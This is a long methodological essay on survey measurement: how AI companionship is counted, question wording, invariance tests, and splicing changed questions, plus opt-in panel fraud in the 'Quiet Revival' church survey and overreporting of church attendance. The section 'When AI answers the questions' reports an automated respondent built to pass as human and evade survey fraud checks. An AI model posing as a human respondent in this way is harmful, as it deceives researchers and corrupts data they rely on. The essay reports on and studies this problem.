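The British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 adults at the start of an experiment. A third had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year; 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. The sample resembled the British population on census characteristics, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so it probably included few people who dislike chatbots.

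The reference period matters because many people do these things rarely. Suppose each person in a population turns to a chatbot for comfort at random moments, averaging three times a year. A survey would find that about 95 percent had done so in the past year, 78 percent in the past six months, and 6 percent in the past week.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's figures for a much younger group. Gallup questioned 15,925 people between 28 May and 21 August, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). Age and country both affect the results. The share of young American adults who get emotional support from chatbots is twice the national figure, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Almost 40 percent of young Brazilians use AI daily, compared with about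 20 percent of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The "advice" in the 68 percent figure can cover which laptop to buy as well as whether to leave a boyfriend. In Elon's group, more people had asked for practical advice on everyday situations (48 percent) than for advice on personal matters.

| People surveyed | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | "Ever use" | 10% |
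| The same | Companionship | "Ever use" | 4% |
| 4,031 US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of seven uses, including entertainment | Past six months | 27% |
| 2,028 UK adults entering an experiment, 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Past year | 33% |
| The same | The same | Daily | 4% |
| 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, summer 2026 | Companionship | None reported | 33% |
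| The same | Advice | None reported | 68% |

Other surveys of young people vary even more. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17. Gallagher's *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (2025) reports that a third of them used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, while The Express Tribune (2025) reports from the same research that nearly three quarters had used companion platforms at all. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had "interacted with an AI companion", but only two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The Star's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that over 60 percent of AI users aged 11 to 25 in four European countries called AI their "life adviser" or "confidant".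 Published figures for how many young people have an AI companion can therefore range from a third to four fifths.

In Elon's survey, the same 1,000 companion users answered several overlapping questions in the same week, so, unlike in comparisons between surveys, different respondents can't explain the differences in the answers. When they marked their uses from a list, 20 percent chose loneliness, but 38 percent agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone." Similarly, 17 percent described AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante when they could also call it "just a tool" or "mostly a tool", but 31 percent called it a friend when asked simply whether they considered it one.

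This is partly the familiar problem that people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, but the effect is large. The two answers about loneliness are 18 points apart. At the rate calculated earlier for generational replacement, half a point a year, an average would take 36 years to move that far.

### Do not change the measure

Survey researchers have a rule for this, which the statistician Albert Beaton put as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Beaton was thinking of an American national test that in 1986 seemed to show that 17-year-olds' reading had fallen sharply in two years. The organisers had rearranged the test booklets and changed the timing. In 1988 they gave the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of pupils and found that these changes had caused much of the apparent drop.

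*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes a milder break of this kind in Pew's series on chatbots. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, and 33 percent of all adults had. In 2026 Pew asked everyone whether they *ever use* one, and 49 percent did. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would probably say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change of tense may hide some of the growth. Asking people who had heard nothing about chatbots has the opposite effect, but by 2026 they were only 13 percent of adults and few of them can have been users. Chatbot use clearly grew, though perhaps not by exactly 16 points.

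The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the same core AI questions in early 2026 and again that summer. With about 1,300 people in each survey, the comparison could reliably detect only changes of more than 5 points, but such a change would not come from new wording.

### The missing item in the postmaterialism battery

A survey question can keep the same wording and still measure different things over time. The best-known dispute about this concerns the work of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In the early 1970s, Inglehart proposed that people who had grown up in the security and prosperity after the Second World War would worry less about material safety and care more about freedom and self-expression, newer priorities he called postmaterialist.

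To measure materialist and postmaterialist values, surveys asked respondents to choose the two most important of four goals for their country: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose more say and free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. The battery is short and cheap, and it spread to dozens of countries.

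In 1991 Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out that the list contains nothing about unemployment. A man who cares most about the economy and next most about free speech might choose prices and free speech in 1980, when prices are soaring, and count as mixed. By 1985 inflation has fallen but his neighbours are losing their jobs. Since he can't choose jobs, he chooses free speech and more say in government. He now counts as a postmaterialist, though his values are the same and his economic worries may be worse.

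Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) tested this argument in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, with survey experiments in Canada and Germany. They randomly assigned respondents either the usual list of goals or one that replaced the goal about rising prices with one about unemployment. With the second list, more people counted as materialists and fewer as postmaterialists. Clarke and colleagues concluded that much of the recorded shift toward postmaterialism came from how the list interacted with economic conditions.

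Inglehart and Abramson defended the measure in *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999). Inglehart's side had long accepted that inflation temporarily pushes answers toward materialism, and treated this as a period effect. Their main evidence was that younger cohorts remained more postmaterialist than older ones through good years and bad. They could also point to a longer battery of twelve goals, in which each item has less effect on the result.

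This defends the cohort effect well, but the national trend less well. A missing item can make a whole country's answers rise and fall with the economy, but it would create a lasting gap between generations only if they reacted to the omission differently. Comparing the national average in a year of high inflation with the average in a year of high unemployment therefore partly measures the economy, even if the question's wording is identical.

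### The same words for a different thing

The difficulty is greater with AI because AI itself is changing. Since December 2022, Pew has asked Americans how often they "interact with artificial intelligence (AI)". The share who answered several times a day or more was 28 percent that month, 22 percent in February 2024 and 36 percent in February 2026.

The early fall probably doesn't mean that people were using AI less. ChatGPT was spreading quickly at the time, and neither search engines nor phones were losing their AI features. Sampling error can't explain the fall either, because six points is far too much for surveys of this size. ChatGPT may have changed what people took "AI" to mean. In 2022 a respondent might have counted film recommendations and voice assistants, but by 2024 "AI" may have meant chatbots, which most people did not use. Earlier survey questions could also have influenced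 the answers.

In 2026 Pew asked people for the first time what kind of AI comes to mind first. Chatbots led with 29 percent, ahead of robots and science fiction at 8 percent and images and videos at 7 percent. Only 2 percent named virtual assistants such as Siri. Unfortunately, nobody has the same figures from 2022, but if Pew repeats the question, researchers will be able to see when the meaning of "AI" changes.

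People also use AI without noticing it or calling it AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49 percent use chatbots. Another 10 percent were unsure whether they read the summaries. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might type her question into a search engine, read a few sentences written by an AI system, and truthfully tell an interviewer that she never uses a chatbot. If search engines and chatbots continue to merge, a survey could show advice-seeking from chatbots levelling off even though advice-seeking from AI is still rising.

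Familiarity can also change the standards by which people judge their own behaviour. Medical researchers call this response shift. Patients who adapt to an illness, for example, may rate their health as good in a condition they would once have rated as poor. Someone who told ChatGPT about her divorce in 2023 may have found it strange enough to remember and report as emotional support. By 2030 she may have similar conversations every week and think of them as looking something up. Reported use of AI for companionship would then fall as the practice became normal. It could also rise without any change in behaviour if people became less embarrassed to admit to it. Researchers cannot simply correct for this error because its direction is hard to predict.

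### Testing for measurement invariance

*Measurement invariance* means that a question measures the same thing in the same way across years, generations or countries. If it holds, two people with the same underlying attitude should have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of their group or the year they were asked.

Researchers usually test for it with several questions about one trait, such as emotional attachment to AI. They assume that a person's answer to each question follows

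answer = *t* + *w* × attachment + noise,

where *w* is how strongly that question responds to attachment and *t* is the answer they would expect from someone at the zero point of the attachment scale. They fit this model to two years of data together, at first letting *t* and *w* differ between the years. Then they require each question to have the same *w* in both years, and after that the same *t* as well. If a requirement makes the model fit the answers noticeably worse, invariance has failed at that step. Comparing averages between years requires both to hold.

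Suppose a survey has three questions about attachment to AI, scored from 1 to 5, and one of them is whether people would miss AI if it disappeared. Over five years the average score on that question rises by 0.6 because people now depend on AI for their tax returns, while scores on the other two stay level. The average of the three rises by 0.2, although nobody has become more attached. The test can detect this because scores on the three questions no longer move together.

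The usual test fails if the answers to all the questions shift together. If familiarity adds *d* × *w* to the answer to every question, the result is identical to an increase of *d* in everyone's attachment. As with age, period and cohort effects, two explanations fit the data equally well, and a larger sample can't distinguish them. The test also needs several questions about the same trait, whereas most of the AI figures above rest on a single question.

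The same doubt affects comparisons between countries. In Gallup's study, almost half of young Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. Australians may have better relationships with chatbots, or they may give similar relationships higher ratings.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) corrected for differences in how people use a rating scale by asking respondents to rate fictional people as well as themselves. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say in their government than Mexican respondents did. Once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the fictional people, the order reversed. A survey on AI could describe a man who consults a chatbot before every phone call to his mother and ask how dependent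 he is. If ratings of the same man fell over ten years, the public's threshold for calling someone dependent would have risen. The method works only if people judge the fictional man by the same standard as themselves, which is doubtful for habits they find embarrassing.

### Asking about acts

Questions about specific acts generally remain comparable for longer than questions that use labels such as "companion" or "AI". YouGov (2026) asked Australians whether they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, and 15 percent said they had. A respondent can answer that without deciding whether the chatbot is a friend. Pew took a similar approach to household devices, first asking whether people had a doorbell, then explaining that some doorbells use AI to recognise a visitor and send an alert, and then asking whether theirs did.

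Questions about advice-seeking may work best if they begin with the problem and mention the technology later. An interviewer could ask respondents where they turned for help the last time they disagreed with someone close to them: a friend, a relative, a search engine, a chatbot, or nobody. The question would still make sense if the word "chatbot" fell out of use, and it would show whether people were turning to friends less often. A follow-up about what the person did next could help separate advice-seeking from delegated judgment, which neither Pew's nor Elon's questions do. However, people forget, and their last disagreement may have been months ago.

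However, replacing an old question with a better one breaks the series. Researchers can repair the break with a *split sample*, randomly giving some respondents the old wording and others the new. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the wording. Pew Research Center already assigns its respondents at random to one of two forms. In the February survey, it asked half about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. The same method could compare two wordings. A year in which a survey uses both wordings is an overlap year.

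### Joining two series

In this invented example, a survey of 2,000 people in 2026 finds that 10 percent use a chatbot for emotional support. In 2028 the organisers write a better question and split the sample, with 1,000 people for each version. The old question gives 14 percent and the new one 21 percent. In 2030 they ask 2,000 people only the new question and get 27 percent.

Comparing 2026 directly with 2030 would show a rise of 17 points, but 7 of those come from the change in wording. To join the series, the researchers compare only answers to the same question. Results from the old version rose by 4 points up to 2028, and results from the new version rose by 6 points after that, so the joined series rises by 10 points.

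The price is extra uncertainty, because this estimate depends on four percentages instead of two, and each has its own sampling error. The variance of a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the four variances add up:

(0.10 × 0.90)/2,000 + (0.14 × 0.86)/1,000 + (0.21 × 0.79)/1,000 + (0.27 × 0.73)/2,000 ≈ 0.00043.

The square root is about 0.021, so the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.1 points. If the organisers had kept the old question and found 20 percent in 2030, the rise would also have been 10 points, but with a margin of only 2.2 points. Two thirds of the variance in the joined series comes from the overlap year, so extra money is best spent there. Putting each version to 5,000 people in 2028 would reduce the margin to 2.8 points. Asking the same people both questions would also reduce it, but their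 first answer might influence the second.

The calculation assumes that the new question always gives a figure 7 points higher than the old one, and the margin of error doesn't account for the chance that this is wrong. The new question might instead give a figure one and a half times as high, which fits the 2028 figures equally well. In that case, the 27 percent in 2030 corresponds to 18 percent on the old question, and the rise since 2026 is 8 points instead of 10.

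A second overlap year with a large enough sample would help decide between these assumptions. Surveys on AI also need one because the correction from 2028 can gradually go out of date. If the old question mentions chatbots and the new one describes an act, the gap between their results will change as AI moves into search engines and phones. The organisers can track this change by still asking a small random part of the sample the old question every few years, even if they no longer think it is a good question.

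## Who answers the survey: opt-in panels and false respondents

Even a well-worded question gives a wrong figure if enough respondents are not who they claim to be. This happened recently to a much-quoted British survey of churchgoing, which used an opt-in panel, as many surveys about AI do.

### The Quiet Revival

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a charity that publishes Bibles, announced that churches in England and Wales were growing quickly. Its report, *The Quiet Revival*, compared two surveys by the polling company YouGov, one of 19,101 adults in 2018 and one of 13,146 in 2024. The share who were Christian and went to church at least monthly rose from 8 to 12 percent. Among people aged 18 to 24, monthly churchgoing rose from 4 to 16 percent, and among young men from 4 to 21 percent, according to Christian Daily's *'Quiet Revival'*. The Bible Society gave both surveys a margin of error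 of 1 percent at a 99 percent confidence level.

That margin would be about right for random samples of this size. But YouGov's panel members choose to join and earn rewards for completing surveys, and the formula doesn't account for who joins or whether they answer honestly.

David Voas, co-author of the studies of American religion discussed earlier, made this objection in June 2025. Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025) sets out his argument. A few months before the Bible Society's second survey, YouGov asked 30,000 people a similar question for the British Election Study. Only 6.6 percent were Christians who attended church monthly, down from 8.0 percent in 2015. The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a probability sample, showed a fall from 12.2 percent in 2018 to 9.3 percent in 2023.

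YouGov replied that its two surveys had different answer options and different weights. It weighted the election survey to reduce the influence of people with a strong interest in politics, who also seem to go to church more. The answer options cannot explain much of the difference, because even if everyone who told the election survey that their attendance "varies too much to say" had gone every month, the 6.6 percent would have become only 8. Humanists UK campaigns on behalf of non-religious people and wanted the report retracted, but it reasonably concluded that if the choice of weights can nearly double a result, the true margin of error is much larger than 1 percent.

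The churches' own counts also conflicted with the report. Weekly attendance in the Church of England fell by 24 percent between 2018 and 2024, and Catholic attendance fell by 27 percent between 2018 and 2023. According to Emma Fowle in the magazine Premier Christianity, the Christian journalist Tim Wyatt argues that a revival on this scale would require millions of new worshippers in smaller churches that publish no comparable figures.

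In early 2026, Conrad Hackett's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, published by Pew Research Center, compared opt-in surveys, which had repeatedly found young British adults to be surprisingly religious, with random-sample surveys, which had not. In the Bible Society's opt-in surveys, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were churchgoing Christians more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. In British Social Attitudes, which uses random samples, it fell from 8 to 6 percent. Those samples included only about 650 and 740 young people, so the small fall could be chance, but a tripling would almost certainly have shown up.

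On 26 March 2026 the Bible Society withdrew the report. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov said it had reanalysed the data with better tools and found fraudulent respondents. The rate was higher than in its other polls of the time, and high enough to make "a few points difference to the key result". Staff had not properly applied some of the available anti-fraud measures. YouGov could not work out what the result would have been without the error, because some of its newer checks cannot be run on old data.

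The Bible Society blamed YouGov. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026), the Bible Society had delayed publication for three months to question the data, but as a client it had no access to the fraud-detection systems and relied on YouGov's repeated assurances. Voas answered that experts had spent most of a year telling the Bible Society why its figures were probably wrong. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* reports that he also complained that the Bible Society had refused to let other researchers study the data. The Bible Society probably could not have found the fraud itself, but it could have compared its results with the churches' attendance figures before publishing, which the report did not do.

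The Bible Society still says that some kind of revival is under way. It cites rising Bible sales, more adult baptisms, and a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended church monthly, compared with 34 percent of older Christians. Thomason (2026), in *One group still sees revival in UK although other polls don't agree*, notes that teenage and adult baptisms in the Church of England rose only from 7,800 to 8,700 in a year, whereas *The Quiet Revival* originally claimed more than two million extra churchgoers.

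NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, answered the point about young Christians in *No revival in sight*. Young Christians are more likely to attend church than Christians aged 55 and over, by about six percentage points since the pandemic, but the gap was seven points before it. Only 25 percent of people under 35 now identify as Christian, compared with 52 percent of those aged 55 and over. If people who rarely attend stop calling themselves Christian, the remaining Christians will look more devout even though nobody has started going to church.

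YouGov and the Bible Society agreed to repeat the survey with about 13,000 people, and the Bible Society also planned probability surveys with other companies. Its chief executive, Paul Williams, told the blog Psephizo to expect a report "probably in October" 2026 (*What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*). No results appear to have been published by early December.

### Why rare behaviours suffer most

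Suppose a fraction *f* of a sample consists of false respondents, of whom a fraction *y* say yes to some question. If the true share among genuine respondents is *t*, the survey will report

(1 − *f*) × *t* + *f* × *y*.

If 5 percent of a sample of young people are false respondents, 90 percent of them say yes when asked about a behaviour, and the true share is 4 percent, the reported share is 3.8 + 4.5 = 8.3 percent. The same false respondents would distort the estimate for a common behaviour much less.

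| True share | Reported share | False answers among all the yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.3% | 54% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 52% | 9% |

At these rates, false respondents making up about 5 percent of the whole sample would be enough to turn a true 8 percent into the 12 percent the Bible Society reported. Among people aged 18 to 24, false respondents would have to make up about 14 percent to turn 4 percent into 16. That is a large share, but Pew once found that 12 percent of young respondents in an opt-in sample claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 1 percent of those aged 65 and over. The questionnaire may also have contributed. It was long and mostly about the Bible, and Humanists UK suspects that less religious people gave up halfway and so were left out of the results.

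False respondents can be counted as churchgoers without meaning to be. The Bible Society's question offered nine frequencies from "daily" to "never", and five of them counted as monthly or more, so a person clicking at random would be counted as a churchgoer 56 percent of the time. Elon University's definition of an AI companion user is more exposed to this because it accepts any of seven uses. Someone who ticked each use with an even chance would qualify 99 percent of the time. Elon's figures for personal advice and loneliness were close to those from Pew's random sample, which suggests that false respondents did not distort them badly.

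False respondents are a particular problem in samples of young people because fewer young people join panels. YouGov says fraudsters pose as members of hard-to-reach groups because they expect more surveys and rewards, and that those groups have few genuine respondents. The Bible Society's survey was particularly vulnerable because it had quotas for young people by ethnicity.

Measurements of small changes can also be wrong, because the share of false respondents can change. If it grows from 1 to 5 percent while the true rate of AI companionship stays at 4 percent, the reported rate rises from 4.9 to 8.3 percent. Generational replacement at half a point a year would take about seven years to produce the same increase. Better fraud control can cause the opposite error and hide real growth. YouGov says that fewer than 1 percent of its British panellists now fail its checks. If false respondents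 fell from 5 to 1 percent while the true rate of AI companionship grew from 4 to 7 percent, the survey would show a slight decline, from 8.3 to 7.8 percent. Interviewing more people would not correct either error.

False answers can also create links between unrelated behaviours. In a hypothetical survey, 4 percent of genuine respondents have an AI companion, and 10 percent are lonely whether or not they have one. False respondents make up 5 percent of the sample and independently answer yes to each question 90 percent of the time. The survey would find that 53 percent of AI companion users are lonely, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. A researcher could easily publish this as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, or that lonely people turn to chatbots, even though the two are unrelated among genuine respondents.

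### When AI answers the questions

Many false respondents are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money. Litman concludes that much of what looks like automated traffic comes from people in other countries who speak little English.

AI could make the problem worse because it writes good English and costs little. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that completed surveys and avoided detection. In his abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

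Westwood showed that this is possible but did not show that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could cause problems but argue that Westwood and later papers overstate them and conflate distinct risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise the company.

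Prolific also funded the most direct measurement so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that was probably not written by a human. At a thirteenth company, about 16 percent of 400 responses did. That company supplied more suspicious responses than the other twelve combined, so researchers can infer little about a particular sample from an industry average.

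Genuine respondents also use AI to write their answers, either to polish their prose or to avoid writing anything themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested ways to detect and reduce this, and found that shortening a survey or asking people not to use AI had relatively little effect. It also tested AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that can operate a web browser, and these often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. But *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that other agents will be harder to deal with.

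People who let AI write their survey answers are a particular loss for research on gradual social change, because they probably rely on AI more than most. When a survey asks how they feel about AI, it receives a chatbot's wording instead of theirs. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) links this use of AI to answers becoming more alike. A researcher who saw open-ended answers converge over several years might conclude that opinions were converging, when only the writing had changed.

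Fully automated respondents could also shift the averages. Suppose 40 percent of people think AI improves their lives, and automated respondents say so 80 percent of the time. If automated respondents grow from none to a tenth of the sample, the reported share rises to 44 percent even though no one has changed their mind. If the share among real people fell to 36 percent over the same period, the survey would report 40.4 percent and hide the fall.

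Removing suspicious answers afterwards only partly solves the problem. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares the findings of four surveys with and without such answers, and reports that automated detectors have limits and that researchers still need to read the responses themselves. This is slow, and it can't be done for multiple-choice answers because they contain no written response.

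### Defences and what they cost

Probability samples remove most of the opportunity for fraud because the researchers choose the respondents. British Social Attitudes draws addresses at random from the Post Office's list, and Pew recruits its American panel by mail. A fraudster cannot volunteer for either, let alone join more than once. But someone who is selected can still ask a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire.

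Such samples are expensive, so they are usually small. In 2024 British Social Attitudes had 206 respondents who belonged to a non-Christian religion. The share of this group who attended services weekly rose from 26 percent in 2023 to 39 percent and then fell to 23, and NatCen cautions that estimates for so few people are more likely to vary by chance. People with AI companions would be a similarly small group in most national surveys.

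Response rates have also been falling for decades. Researchers know each person's chance of being selected but not their chance of replying. Weighting by age or education corrects the result only if people who reply resemble those of the same age and education who don't. That assumption is doubtful for AI companionship, because someone who prefers a chatbot's company may also be less willing to talk to an interviewer. If such people became harder to recruit each year, surveys would miss a growing part of the change.

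Interviewing people in person confirms that they are real, but it also affects what they report. People tend to overstate respectable habits such as churchgoing and are probably reluctant to tell an interviewer that they confide in a chatbot. A survey that moved from home visits to the web could therefore record a fall in churchgoing and a rise in AI companionship when neither had changed.

British Social Attitudes made this change in 2020, so part of the fall in churchgoing it has recorded since 2018 may come from the new method. The churches' counts, which do not depend on interviews, suggest that much of the fall is real. The evidence against a revival among the young is stronger because it does not require comparing results from before and after the change. From 2022 to 2025, with the method unchanged, weekly attendance at Christian services among people under 35 was 3, 5, 3 and 4 percent.

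Researchers can check a survey's estimate of church attendance against churches' own counts, but no such count exists for people who confide in chatbots. They can still ask opt-in respondents a few questions whose answers are known from official statistics, such as whether they hold a driving licence, and distrust the sample if the results are far off. They can also include a claim that almost nobody could truthfully make. If 6 percent of young respondents say they can operate a nuclear submarine, a finding that 8 percent of them have an AI companion is unreliable, because false answers could account for most of it.

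## Belief and practice: what people say and what they do

Genuine respondents can mislead researchers too, because people often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. Researchers can also ask about the wrong aspect of that behaviour. A woman may believe in God, attend Mass and call herself a Catholic, or do only one of these, and each can change at a different time. Sociologists of religion therefore measure belief, practice and belonging separately. Research on AI similarly needs to measure use and trust separately, since a person can consult a chatbot every day while distrusting it.

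### Believing without belonging

In late twentieth-century Britain, few people went to church regularly but many still professed some kind of faith. Davie (1990), in *Believing without belonging*, asked whether this was the future of religion in the country. In 2001, Davie defined the pattern as one in which general statements of belief and calling oneself Anglican or Catholic remain fairly common, while regular practice and assent to specific Christian doctrines drop sharply. "Belonging" here means taking part, but other sociologists use the word for the religious label a person claims, which has caused some confusion.

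Voas and Crockett replied in *Religion in Britain* (2005) that belief was declining too. In two long-running British surveys, it had fallen at the same rate as affiliation and attendance. Fewer people believed than claimed a religion, so belonging without believing was, if anything, the more common pattern.

About half the population in most European countries is neither devout nor wholly unreligious, according to Storm's *Halfway to heaven*. Some of these people believe without belonging to a religion, and others belong without believing. In *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*, Voas (2009) called this loose attachment "fuzzy fidelity" and argued that it is a stage of religious decline. As strong religion weakens, the moderate group first grows, then shrinks as new generations lose interest altogether.

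A single survey cannot easily show whether a large moderately religious group is a temporary stage or a lasting state. Voas relied on the first round of the European Social Survey. In every country, each generation was less religious than the one before, but some of that difference could have come from age. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity*, a later study, compared a simulation of the theory with nine rounds of the same survey. Its results also pointed to a cohort effect, with religion passing less fully from one generation to the next.

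### Three stages of decline

In *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (2025), Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues proposed that religion declines in a fixed order. Participation in public rituals falls first, then the importance people give religion, and finally the share who identify with any religion. This sequence happens as younger generations replace older ones, and seldom within one person's life.

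Stolz and colleagues argue that people first give up the parts of religion that take the most effort. Weekly worship takes time and energy, while calling oneself a Lutheran takes almost none, so people keep the label longest. Stolz and colleagues also draw on the idea that people more readily believe what others back up with demanding actions, so parents who teach their children religion but stop going to services will tend to raise less religious children.

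To test the sequence, they used Pew surveys conducted in 111 countries between 2008 and 2023. In each country they compared adults under 40 with older adults on three measures: attending services weekly, calling religion very important, and identifying with a religion. They then ranked the countries from most to least religious on an index combining the same three measures.

*How religion declines around the world* (Hackett, 2025) gives examples of each stage. In Senegal, 78 percent of older adults attend religious services weekly, and the share is 14 points lower among younger adults, but nearly everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and considers religion very important. In the United States, younger adults are less likely to attend weekly, to consider religion very important, and to identify with a religion. In Denmark, few people of any age attend weekly, and the main age gap is in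 belonging. Among older Danes, 79 percent have a religion, and the share is 26 points lower among those under 40. Stolz and colleagues found the same overall pattern in 58 countries covered by the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

Some countries do not fit the theory. In Russia, Serbia, Georgia and other eastern post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, the generations differ little, and in some the young are more religious. Stolz and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that communist governments had suppressed religion and that a nationalist revival followed the Soviet collapse. Poland and the Czech Republic, which had no comparable revival, fit fairly well. Israel is another exception, partly because religious families there have more children. Muslim-majority countries show only the first two steps so far. The most religious countries, such as Ethiopia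 and Niger, show almost no gaps or reversed ones, and Stolz and colleagues class them as not having started. This classification may be correct, but it makes it hard to use any very religious country as evidence against the theory.

The sequence could also depend partly on how strict each measure is. Suppose that a young person's odds of meeting each of the three standards are 0.6 times those of an older person. If 50 percent of older adults attend weekly, 37.5 percent of younger ones will, a gap of 12.5 points. If 98 percent of older adults have a religion, 96.7 percent of younger ones will, a gap of 1.3 points. A very religious country would therefore seem to be losing only participation, even though the odds ratio between generations was the same on all three measures. In a very secular country, where hardly anyone attends, the gap would appear in belonging. Stolz and colleagues report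 that other cut-offs for attendance and importance gave similar results. Stricter standards also often demand more of people, so the explanation based on how much each practice demands may still hold.

Another objection is that people become more religious with age. The paper's answer is that it would be odd for ageing to raise attendance in religious countries but affiliation in secular ones. The same arithmetic weakens this answer, because an equal boost to the odds of all three measures would produce exactly that pattern. Long survey series favour a generational explanation in Western countries, but the paper acknowledges that the evidence is thinner elsewhere.

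The evidence is weakest on change over time. Most of it compares countries at a single moment and treats Senegal as being at an earlier stage of the same process as Denmark. Only 17 countries had five or more survey waves. To use them, Stolz and colleagues assumed that all countries secularise at the same speed and placed each on a common timeline according to how religious it was. They estimated that the whole process takes close to 250 years, of which the surveys cover about 40. South Africa became more religious on all three measures, and the model fit the data on belonging least well. European history gives some independent support for the order of decline, since participation there began to fall in the nineteenth century and belonging only in the 1960s.

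Landon Schnabel, who had argued that intense religion was persisting in America, told Religion News Service that the model fits recent data but may miss longer cycles. The Harvard scholar Gina Zurlo suggested that religion may be turning private instead of declining. Asking people how important religion is to them should detect some of this, though one question can hardly cover prayer, scripture and belief in God.

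### Counting people in church

These studies of participation all rely on what people say they do. In 1993 Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared such answers with attendance counts. As Hadaway and Marler (1998) recall in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, about 40 percent of Protestants and 50 percent of Catholics told pollsters they attended church in a given week. Counts showed attendance of 20 percent for Protestants in one Ohio county and 28 percent for Catholics in 18 dioceses. Chaves and Cavendish (1994), in *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance*, extended the Catholic counts to 48 dioceses and found attendance of 26.7 percent.

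The researchers later returned to the Ohio county and counted the people at 38 masses in 13 parishes. They found that 24 percent of Catholics attended in an average week, while 51 percent of Catholics in a local poll said they had been. One man counted mowing the church lawn as attendance, but such answers were rare, and most of the gap remained after they were removed.

Most of the overstatement came from people who considered themselves regular churchgoers. At a large evangelical church in the South, those who wrongly said they had attended were mostly people who normally went every week. Those who went once a month or less usually reported an absence correctly. One active member said she would tell Gallup she had gone even if she had not, and would not regard this as a lie, since a "no" would misrepresent the kind of person she was.

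Another possible explanation is that churchgoers are more willing to take part in surveys. Brenner (2018), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, tested this in the Boston area by sending interviewers to people who had not answered the first invitation. Their reported attendance differed little from that of people who had answered it, so non-response is unlikely to be a major cause.

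People overstate their church attendance less when asked about it less directly. When Gallup gave British respondents a list of things they might have done at the weekend, about 14 percent chose church. When asked the American question, whether they "happened" to attend in the last seven days, 21 percent said yes. Attendance counts suggested a figure of about 10 percent.

Time diaries go further, because the interviewer never mentions church. Presser and Stinson (1998) concluded from diaries that conventional surveys lead people to overreport attendance substantially, which they attributed to the wish to look good. *How Many People Attend Religious Services?* (Lohr 2025) compares Gallup's polls with the 2022 American Time Use Survey. Each diary covers one day, so the weekly figure must lie between the share who attend on a Sunday (14.0 percent) and the sum of the shares for all seven days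 (19.6 percent), which counts some people more than once. Gallup's polls implied about 31.5 percent.

Phone location data give an even lower figure for weekly attendance. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, followed about 2.1 million smartphones over 47 weeks and found that 5 percent of their owners attended weekly, even when 36 weeks counted as enough. In surveys, about 22 percent of people report attending weekly, though some worshippers leave their phones at home. Yet 73 percent of the phones were recorded in a place of worship at least once on its main day of worship, while only 46 percent of people report going even once a year. Funerals may account for some of that difference.

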